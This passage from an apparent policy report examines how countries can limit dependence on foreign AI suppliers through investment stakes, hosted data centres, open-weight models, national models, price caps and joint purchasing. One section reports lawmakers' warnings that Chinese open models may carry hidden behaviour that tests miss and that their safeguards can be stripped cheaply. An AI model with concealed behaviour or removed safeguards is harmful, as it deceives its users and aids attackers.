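These five stakes came to about 8 percent of the fund. Technology companies of all kinds made up 32 percent of its shares, or 23 percent of its total value.

Gulf investors have put more of their money directly into AI developers. HUMAIN, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, invested $3 billion in xAI and received SpaceX shares when xAI and SpaceX merged, Fortune (2026) reported. State funds from Qatar and Oman invested in xAI in 2024. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund set up to invest in AI, co-led Anthropic's February 2026 funding round and aims to manage more than $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Abu Dhabi's older fund Mubadala put $12.9 billion into AI and digital technology in 2025, more than the Kuwaiti and Qatari funds combined, according to The Star's *Sovereign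 funds move into tech with US$15 trillion* (2026).

Singapore's GIC led the same February round with the investment firm Coatue, according to GIC (2026). It also co-led the next round in May, in which Temasek and MGX invested too. The May round brought in $65 billion at the $965 billion valuation, so all its investors together bought 6.7 percent of the company. Anthropic also lists the memory makers Samsung and SK hynix among the round's participants, so South Koreans hold a small stake through private companies.

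### Do the shares pay off when fees rise?

Shares in AI companies protect a country best if it bought them before other investors expected large profits. Suppose a share costs 100 and earns 4 a year. Investors then learn that AI fees will rise and that the share will earn 8, so they bid its price up to 200. A country that already owned the share receives twice as much income and can pay its higher AI bill. A country that buys at 200 earns the same 4 percent it could have earned elsewhere, so it has no extra income to cover the higher fees.

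Anthropic's price rose even more in 2026. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February and, before adding their new money, at $900 billion in May. A fund that waited those three months therefore paid about 2.4 times as much for the same share of the company's future profits. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, finds a similar pattern in world stock markets, where the largest companies make up a bigger share of market value than of earnings. This indicates that investors are already paying for growth they expect.

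Shares can also fall while fees stay high. If competition among AI suppliers drives shares down, the country loses on its shares but pays less for AI, so the hedge works. Shares can also fall for other reasons. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026, 24/7 Wall St. reported, and Reuters reported that the causes included worries about financing and possible delays in building data centres. Those problems don't make AI cheaper, and a shortage of data centres could make it more expensive.

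A larger crash could hurt even a very diversified fund. One scenario in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* assumes that AI raises productivity less than investors expect. The fund's shares lose 53 percent, its bonds gain 10 percent, and the whole fund loses 35 percent. A similar scenario a year earlier produced a loss of only 18 percent. If a country's fund shrank from 75 to 49 percent of GDP, a 4 percent return would cover about two-thirds of a fee bill of 3 percent of GDP. The bill might also shrink if AI proved less useful than expected, but firms that had already dismissed their bookkeepers would still need the service.

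Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's fund, warned that in a depression its transfers to the budget could drop just as tax revenue fell and spending on unemployment benefits rose, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF*. Countries without such a fund are also exposed to a crash. Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) points out that people who own no AI shares also bear the risk of a downturn.

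The country that supplies the AI may also have power over the shares. North American companies make up 57 percent of Norway's shareholdings. Norges Bank cites a government-appointed commission's warning that foreign governments may be more likely to freeze or confiscate a state fund's assets than private investors' assets. The commission didn't consider this a general problem, and a seizure of Norwegian assets by the United States still seems very unlikely. But a country on worse terms with the United States might lose access to its fund in the same dispute that cut off its AI.

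### Why shares bring little control

Shareholders normally elect a company's board, so a large enough stake might seem to give a country a say over its AI supplier. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public shows how a company can sell shares without giving buyers that power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes four of its classes of stock:

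| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | At most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T (one share) | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

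A sovereign fund with a tenth of the Class A shares would have about 5 percent of the vote, and could be outvoted every time even if all the other public shareholders agreed with it. According to the filing, Class A votes will generally make no difference to shareholder decisions or board elections. The exception is when most of the co-founders can't agree, in which case the Class F votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes.

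Anthropic's co-founders own roughly a tenth of its shares, judging by the numbers Lichtenberg reports, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their holding. They can do this without losing the controlling vote, because the Class F share that carries it disappears only after their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. The trust would still choose most of the board after that, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic.

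The largest corporate investors haven't gained much more control through money alone. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic is capped at 12 percent. Anthropic's arrangement is stricter than most, but 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

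Control of the board would also have been useless against the June order, which bound Anthropic whoever owned its shares.

### What a foreign-owned data centre leaves behind

A country can also ask suppliers to build data centres on its territory. The example below is a hypothetical data centre that costs $10 billion, runs at 200 megawatts all year, and sells $2.5 billion of computing a year. The wages, prices and tax rates used are also assumptions.

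| What the foreign owner pays for | Amount |
|---|---|
| Imported chips and equipment | $7 billion, again whenever the chips need replacing |
| Local builders and land | $2 billion, once |
| Electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour | $123 million a year |
| 150 permanent jobs | $9 million a year |
| Property tax, 1% of a $3 billion building | $30 million a year |
| Corporate tax, 25% of a $200 million local profit | $50 million a year |

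After the builders leave, about $212 million a year stays in the country, or 8 percent of sales. More than half of that pays for electricity, and if the power stations burn imported gas, much of that money goes abroad too. The $2 billion that goes to builders is a gain for those who would otherwise be out of work. For those who would have built homes or hospitals instead, the gain is only the difference in what they earn.

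Virginia provides the best evidence on data centres because it has more of them than anywhere else. Most belong to companies from other American states, so the profits leave Virginia much as they would leave a foreign host country. In 2024 the state legislature's research body, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs and added $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy. Most of the benefit came from construction. A typical large building needed about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction and about 50 once it was running.

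In five Virginia localities with established data centres, the industry supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue, largely through taxes on buildings and computers. But a state sales tax exemption saved data centre companies $928 million in one year. A state commission estimated that growing demand for power could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040. Most of the data centres used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more, which matters in a dry region.

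Data centres have strained Ireland's electricity supply. They used 22 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5 percent in 2015, according to the Central Statistics Office, and the grid operator restricted new connections around Dublin. Ireland's large corporate tax receipts don't justify that strain by themselves, because companies can book their profits in Ireland without having servers there.

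A data centre's new grid connection saves other customers money if the data centre covers the connection's full cost and helps pay for existing lines. If the company leaves early or pays a discounted price, households and local businesses make up the difference. Bove reports that Moody's warned that debt-funded AI infrastructure exposes governments to "indirect but potentially material" fiscal risk. The Qatari state fund's $20 billion project to build AI data centres and computing infrastructure equals 9 percent of the country's GDP. Qatar keeps the profits from what it owns, but it also bears the loss if the chips become outdated before they earn back their cost.

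### Tax holidays

Many governments give up some tax revenue to attract data centres. India has announced a 20-year tax holiday, until 2047, for foreign companies that provide cloud services from data centres in India. Uzbekistan offers tax exemptions and discounted electricity.

The tax holiday in India's February 2026 budget plan still leaves some profits taxable. The foreign companies must sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller, which pays tax on its own profit. A local data centre operator in the same group as the foreign company also pays tax, and the authorities will accept a declared profit of 15 percent of its costs. If the invented data centre costs $1.33 billion a year to run, including depreciation of its chips, the local operator declares a profit of $200 million and pays the $50 million in the table. It charges its foreign owner $1.53 billion. The owner keeps the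 remaining $970 million of sales revenue, which must cover costs such as training models, and India doesn't tax any profit left over.

A tax holiday costs a country nothing if the company would otherwise have built elsewhere, but it costs the full tax if the company would have come anyway. Suppose each data centre brings a country $100 million a year even without corporate tax, and the holiday gives up $50 million a year in tax on each. If the holiday attracts one extra data centre but also covers three that would have come without it, the country gains $100 million a year and loses $150 million. India has a large market and many engineers, so some companies would presumably have built there at the normal tax rate.

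Competition between countries can eliminate the tax revenue from hosting data centres. Suppose two neighbouring countries would each attract one data centre. If one abolishes its tax to attract both and the other does the same, each still gets one data centre but neither collects the tax. The Center for Global Development notes that governments often poorly measure the full budget cost of AI industrial policies, which makes such mistakes more likely.

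### Whether hosting gives the country leverage

Servers on its territory give a government leverage over foreign suppliers. If a supplier refuses to pay a digital tax, a court can seize equipment, which is much easier than collecting from a company with no local assets. The government can also demand terms before it grants land, permits and a grid connection. Suppliers currently have good reason to consider them because they need so much computing. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of it.

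The host's position weakens faster than it would with a mine. A copper mine can produce for decades after its owner has paid for it, but AI chips may be outdated in about five years. In the invented example, $7 billion of the $10 billion is spent on chips and other equipment. The owner loses a lot if it leaves in the first year and much less in the fifth, when it has to decide whether to install new chips in this building or in another country. A government that raises taxes sharply after the data centre opens may therefore keep the building but lose the next generation of chips.

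Hosting also doesn't guarantee access to the AI. The June order covered foreign users wherever the servers were, so a data centre in Mumbai or Frankfurt would not have kept Fable 5 available to local users. A host country with a legal right to use the servers and its own model to run on them could make more use of them in a crisis, but it would still depend on foreign suppliers for new chips. In November 2025, Abu Dhabi's G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN each needed approval from the US Commerce Department to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, even though both had plenty of money, electricity and government support.

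## Open models, national models and control of supplier prices

In a crisis, a host country can use the servers on its territory only if it has a model to run on them. It can download one or train its own, or it can try to get better terms from the foreign suppliers it already pays. Each can improve its outside option, but their costs differ greatly.

### AMRO's ladder of control

Quach and Huang rank five ways of using AI by how much control they give the user. Each option in the table gives more control and costs more than the one above it.

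| Way of using AI | Cost | What the user controls | What still depends on foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented frontier model | Lowest, by subscription or use | Instructions, and the work organised around the model | Model version, price, availability, content rules |
| Rented frontier model with the user's own data | Data storage and engineering as well | The documents the model draws on, and part of its behaviour | The same |
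| Open-weight model on a foreign cloud | Cloud rental | Model version and further training | Servers and the law that applies to them, chips, new releases |
| Open-weight model on domestic computers | High and mostly fixed: chips, power, staff | All data going in and out | Chips, new releases |
| Nationally trained model | Very high | Training data and rules of behaviour | Chips |

In the earlier example, the accounting firm could run an open-weight model for 10 a year instead of paying its fee of 30. Only 5 of that 10 would leave the country, but all of it would if the firm ran the model on a foreign cloud.

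A firm can weaken its bargaining position by adding its own data to a rented model. If the supplier trains the model further on the firm's past accounts, the answers improve, but the improved model stays on the supplier's servers, so the firm loses it by leaving. If the firm stores a collection of documents itself, it can take them with it when it leaves.

A firm improves its outside option most by moving to an open-weight model, because it can keep using the weights it has downloaded whatever the developer does. It can also train the model further for its own tasks, though this doesn't add general reasoning ability.

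Domestic computers protect a firm if a foreign government shuts off its cloud access, and an export ban wouldn't stop chips already installed from working. Downloaded weights and installed chips are the closest thing to a stockpile of AI work. Quach and Huang point out that prepaid credits can't serve as a stockpile, because a supplier that suspends a model won't honour them. They recommend using domestic computers for payments, official statistics and public records, and rented models for routine work where an interruption does little harm.

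### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking an open model's test score and finding when a closed model first reached it. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) did this for general ability, as did the research group Epoch AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the lag in finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Britain's AI Security Institute has also estimated this lag, and Semafor reports its results in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, some with published questions and some with secret ones.

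| What the tests cover | Lag | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese) | 93 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| General ability, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days | December 2026 | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January | 4 months | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Software weaknesses | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Barry |
| Software weaknesses | 4–7 months | August 2026 | Semafor |
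| Tests with published questions | 4–6 months | – | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Tests with secret questions | 8–10 months | – | *How far behind are open models?* |

The best Chinese open model now lags by about three months on general ability, and the best American one by about six. Quach and Huang reported a lag of four to six months for June. The longer lag on secret questions suggests that the popular tests overstate what open models can do, perhaps because developers can train for questions they have seen. A country that relies on an open model for security work will probably be further behind than one that uses it for bookkeeping.

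For much office work, it matters little that open models lag closed ones by a few months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that both open and closed models can handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. It also puts the best open model three index points behind the best closed model, at 60 percent of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate of the lag (4.4 months) is close to Epoch AI's.

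Running a large open model takes expensive equipment. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 each have 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes of chip memory before the model does any work. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes, so a firm would need a second server or newer chips. If chips rent for $3 an hour each (an assumed price), two such servers cost about $420,000 a year. That is far too much for a small accounting firm, but a hundred firms sharing the servers would pay $4,200 each. A firm could also spend less by running a model small enough for a consumer graphics card, if it can accept less advanced performance. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, such models match the best models from a year earlier or less.

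### Why an unused fallback lowers the price

Suppose the accounting firm could run an open model for 10 a year, plus switching costs of 6 a year when spread over the contract. The firm values the rented model's better work at 8 a year. The supplier can then charge at most 24, because the firm would do better to leave at any higher fee. The fee drops from 30 to 24 even though the firm never uses the open model.

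The firm can lower the limit further by preparing to move. If it keeps its data in standard formats and tests the open model once a year, moving might cost 2 instead of 6, which would lower the limit to 20. But if open models fell so far behind that the rented model's better work was worth 14 to the firm, the limit without this preparation would return to 30, and the fallback would no longer save the firm any money.

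A supplier that charges every customer the same price has to consider how many might leave, so firms that haven't prepared to switch benefit from those that have. This gives each firm a reason to leave the preparation to others, which is an argument for some public funding. If the supplier negotiates each contract separately, only the prepared firms get a lower price.

Open models already have enough users to worry the leading suppliers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for its customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. It also describes fears that cheap open models will destroy the leading laboratories' profit margins. If that happened, a country that buys AI would benefit from lower prices but have less supplier profit to tax.

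Protecting a country against a cut-off is harder than protecting it against high prices. One firm can switch to an open model at any time, but if a whole country has to switch in the same week, there may not be enough computers. Quach and Huang propose a "controllable productivity floor", made up of open models, guaranteed access to computers, locally held data and people who know how to run the system. It only needs enough capacity for essential work, but the people who would depend on it have to test it regularly in their jobs.

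### Relying on Chinese models

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives warned American companies against using Chinese open models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which used such models for customer service, programming and inventory.

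In a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compare open AI models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American telephone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to trace, since anyone can download, adapt and rename one, then build it into another product.

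They also warn that a Chinese model may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't have to send its data to the developer, but it can't easily rule out hidden behaviour. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. The risk depends on how easily the work can be checked. A person can check the totals in a set of accounts, but a subtle flaw in security software might go unnoticed for years.

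Another objection is that these models give attackers powerful tools. The chairmen say that anyone can strip the safeguards from the Chinese company Zhipu's latest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. This is a serious problem and a reason to restrict the release of such models. But once a model is public, attackers can use it whether or not an accounting firm does, so the danger doesn't give the firm a reason to avoid it.

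A country that uses Chinese open models as a fallback risks becoming dependent on them. According to the report, Chinese developers sell at a loss with state support, and some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The Chinese government may also stop the releases. China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that officials had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu). The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) predicted that such limits would raise costs for many businesses.

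Releases have continued since then, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November. If releases stopped, users could keep the models they had downloaded and wait for better American ones. The House report says the United States has no open model that competes on price and performance, but Amazon released Ergo eleven days later. On Raschka's figures, a country that switched from Chinese models to Ergo would be six months behind the frontier instead of three. If nobody released another open model for a year, the best one would be about 15 months behind and much less useful for bargaining. Congress has advanced a bill to promote American open models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

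### What national models cost

A nationally trained model would protect a country if foreign developers stopped releasing theirs. Quach and Huang list what governments in their region have committed to AI:

| Economy | Public commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| China | $8.2 billion | From 2025 |
| Japan | $7.9 billion, including computer chips | From April 2026 |
| South Korea | $7.3 billion | 2026 |
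| Singapore | $786 million | 2025–2030 |
| Thailand | $750 million | 2026–2027 |
| Philippines | $5.7 million | 2024 |

These programmes also pay for research, training and computers, so they don't show what a model costs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost $388 million. The Philippine commitment would have covered 1.5 percent of that. The estimate leaves out staff, data and failed experiments. The cost of a leading model could exceed $1 billion by 2027, and a country that wants to stay near the frontier has to pay again for each new generation of models.

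The results so far are respectable but well short of the frontier. South Korean organisations released eight notable models in 2025, compared with 56 from the United States and 33 from China. The bar for "notable" is low, since any model whose training computation cost more than $1 million qualifies. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. Singapore's SEA-LION, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and Malaysia's ILMU focus on local languages and needs. Serving those needs is probably the best reason for a small country to develop its own model, because foreign models often do worse in less common languages and know less about local law.

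A national model does less to lower prices than an open model. It reduces what a foreign supplier can charge only if customers would choose it over the best free open model, which otherwise still limits the price. South Korea's spending commitment for 2026 is 13 to 22 times what AMRO estimates the country pays OpenAI. Korea also pays other suppliers, and its bill is growing, but cheaper AI imports alone would hardly justify the spending.

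### Sovereign AI from American suppliers

Many governments buy "sovereign AI" from the same companies they want to depend on less. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) examines what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell under that name, and concludes that the offers often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence on these companies".

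Nvidia has helped set up "AI factories", data centres designed for AI, in 25 countries. Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14 percent of Nvidia's revenue. These centres give some local developers their first access to powerful chips, but a country that later switches to another company's chips has to rewrite much of its software.

The large cloud companies offer three kinds of protection. In the simplest, the American company runs the service but the customer holds the encryption keys. This helps keep data private but doesn't prevent a cut-off. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services, which implies that they could receive one. In the second, a local company runs the cloud using American technology. S3NS, which is majority-owned by the French company Thales, does this with Google's technology. The third is a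 disconnected system inside a secure site, which could keep working during a cut-off. All three can keep data in the country, but they cost more to run than ordinary clouds, so they don't help with high fees.

OpenAI had 18 partnerships under its OpenAI for Countries programme by June 2026. Partners can adapt OpenAI's models to local needs but can't inspect or change the underlying systems. They also depend on the company's investment plans, as Britain found when OpenAI shelved a large data centre project there. Benaich (2025), an investor in AI companies, sees similar dependence in the United Arab Emirates, whose $20 billion project with OpenAI relies on American chips and software.

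Governments that build everything themselves may get less for their money. Quartz reports that the large cloud companies can provide computing faster and more cheaply, partly because they have more bargaining power with Nvidia. These companies also sell sovereign cloud products, and Gartner, an advisory firm for technology buyers, forecasts that worldwide spending on sovereign clouds will rise 35.6 percent this year, according to CIO Dive. Higher spending is not evidence that customers will gain control.

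### Competition law and price caps

Competition law can stop a dominant supplier from making its customers' alternatives worse, for example by bundling AI with office software or forbidding customers to use a rival. It rarely lowers prices directly. American law generally lets a company that lawfully won its monopoly charge what it likes. European law forbids unfair prices, but authorities seldom bring cases over them because they have to show what a fair price would be. A small country can enforce its rules on a supplier's local contracts and affiliates, but it can't break up a supplier based in the United States.

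A government could instead cap the price of AI. The cap would have to cover both access and usage fees, or a supplier could make up its losses by raising the uncapped fee. It would also need to specify the quality of the service, or the supplier could offer a slower or older model at the capped price. One workable rule would forbid a supplier from charging more than it does in its home market, which officials could check against published prices without knowing the supplier's costs. However, this rule would not lower a price that is high everywhere.

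If a country caps a foreign AI supplier's fee, whether the supplier leaves depends less on that country than on which others might copy the cap. Suppose the supplier charges each firm 30 everywhere, and serving one more firm costs it 1. A country with 1 percent of its customers caps the fee at 10. The supplier would still earn 9 on each firm there, so it should stay if no other country follows. But if countries with another 10 percent of its customers adopt the same cap, it loses 20 on each firm in those countries. If leaving would deter them, the supplier does better to leave once the chance that they would otherwise follow exceeds 4.5 percent. If a bloc with 20 percent of its customers imposed the first cap instead, that chance would have to exceed 90 percent.

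Technology companies have carried out such threats. In August 2023, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada because a new law would have made it pay publishers. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy in March 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator, but returned about four weeks later with changes to its privacy notices and age checks. Those changes cost OpenAI little, whereas a price cap that spread to other countries could be very expensive. A small country that wants a price cap would therefore need partners, or a fallback good enough to replace the supplier.

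### Moving between suppliers and buying together

Portability rules make it cheaper for customers to leave a supplier, which limits what it can charge without regulating its prices. Jurisdictions with large markets can impose duties on suppliers directly. The EU's Data Act, for example, requires cloud companies to help customers switch to a rival.

Small countries can get much of the same benefit by regulating the customers. A government can require its ministries, banks and hospitals to keep their data and test results in portable formats, to connect to AI through software that works with several models, and to practise switching suppliers. Quach and Huang recommend similar conditions for public contracts, along with notice of changes to the model and a workable right to leave. A supplier that refuses such a contract can lose the business to a rival. These rules cost money, and a firm that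 uses only features common to all suppliers may miss the best features of each.

Joint purchasing gives small countries some of the bargaining power of a large one. Latin American and Caribbean governments have bought vaccines together for decades through a fund at the Pan American Health Organization. Quach and Huang suggest that governments in their region could buy AI the same way for public institutions and researchers.

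The group doesn't need legal power over the supplier. Its members should resist separate offers and avoid giving the whole contract to the cheapest bidder. If ten health ministries build their systems around one company's AI, they get a discount now but will be in a weak bargaining position when the contract comes up for renewal. Splitting the work between two suppliers, or reserving part of it for an open model, costs more at first but keeps an alternative in use.

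### Keeping people who can do the work

Some services, such as hospital admissions and pension payments, can't stop while staff install another model. People may have to take over in the meantime, and keeping them in practice also slows the loss of skill that can let a supplier charge more when its contract is renewed.

Suppose the accounting firm has people do a tenth of the work it could hand to AI. This costs 5 a year in wages instead of 3 in fees. If those people can keep the essential work going during a cut-off and prevent a loss of 40, the extra 2 is worth paying when the chance of a cut-off exceeds 5 percent a year. A firm whose clients could wait two weeks for their accounts has much less to lose, so the extra cost probably isn't worthwhile.

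Quach and Huang want governments to monitor entry-level hiring, support apprenticeships that use AI, and encourage employers to redesign junior jobs around checking results, exercising judgement and dealing with clients. These measures would help young people start careers, but critical services would also need regular practice working without AI. Such practice becomes less realistic as AI takes on work that human staff never did, such as reading every transaction in a payment system for signs of fraud.

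Foreign suppliers have no say in how a country trains its workers, so even the smallest government can adopt such a policy. The difficulty is domestic, because the extra wages appear in every budget, while suppliers may never cut off access. A finance minister looking for savings will be tempted to reduce those wages first.

### When self-sufficiency costs more than dependence

Full self-sufficiency would mean producing everything from chips to models. Quach and Huang consider this unrealistic for most countries in their region and warn that attempting it would raise the cost of AI and delay its benefits. In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) describe the common view that only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China can achieve it. They propose that other countries coordinate and specialise instead.

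A rough calculation shows why. Take a country with a GDP of $500 billion, a little larger than the Philippines. Suppose it pays 1 percent of GDP in AI fees, half of which is rent, and faces a 5 percent chance each year of a cut-off that would cost 3 percent of GDP. Self-sufficiency could save at most the rent (0.5 percent of GDP) and the expected damage (0.15 percent), or $3.25 billion a year. By comparison, private investors put $240 billion into American AI in 2025.

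The country also has cheaper ways to get much of this benefit. If open models, portability rules and trained staff removed two-thirds of the rent and the risk, self-sufficiency would be worth only another $1.1 billion a year. That might pay for the computing to train one leading model in 2027, but not for the staff, the computers to run it or a chip industry. If firms had to use a national model that was worse than foreign ones, the lost productivity could cost more than the rent did.

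The result depends on the assumed risk. If a cut-off had a 20 percent chance of happening each year and cost 10 percent of GDP, the expected damage alone would be $10 billion a year, which would justify a much larger programme. The calculation also leaves out the skills and companies that building AI at home can create.

The size of the economy matters even more. In an economy of $20 trillion, roughly that of the European Union, the original assumptions give a benefit of $130 billion a year, or $43 billion once the cheaper measures are in place. The lower figure is still about two and a half times the $17 billion that private investors put into AI in the EU in 2025. A joint European model could therefore be worth its cost even though 27 national ones would not be, provided that the governments could agree on who would build it and pay for it.
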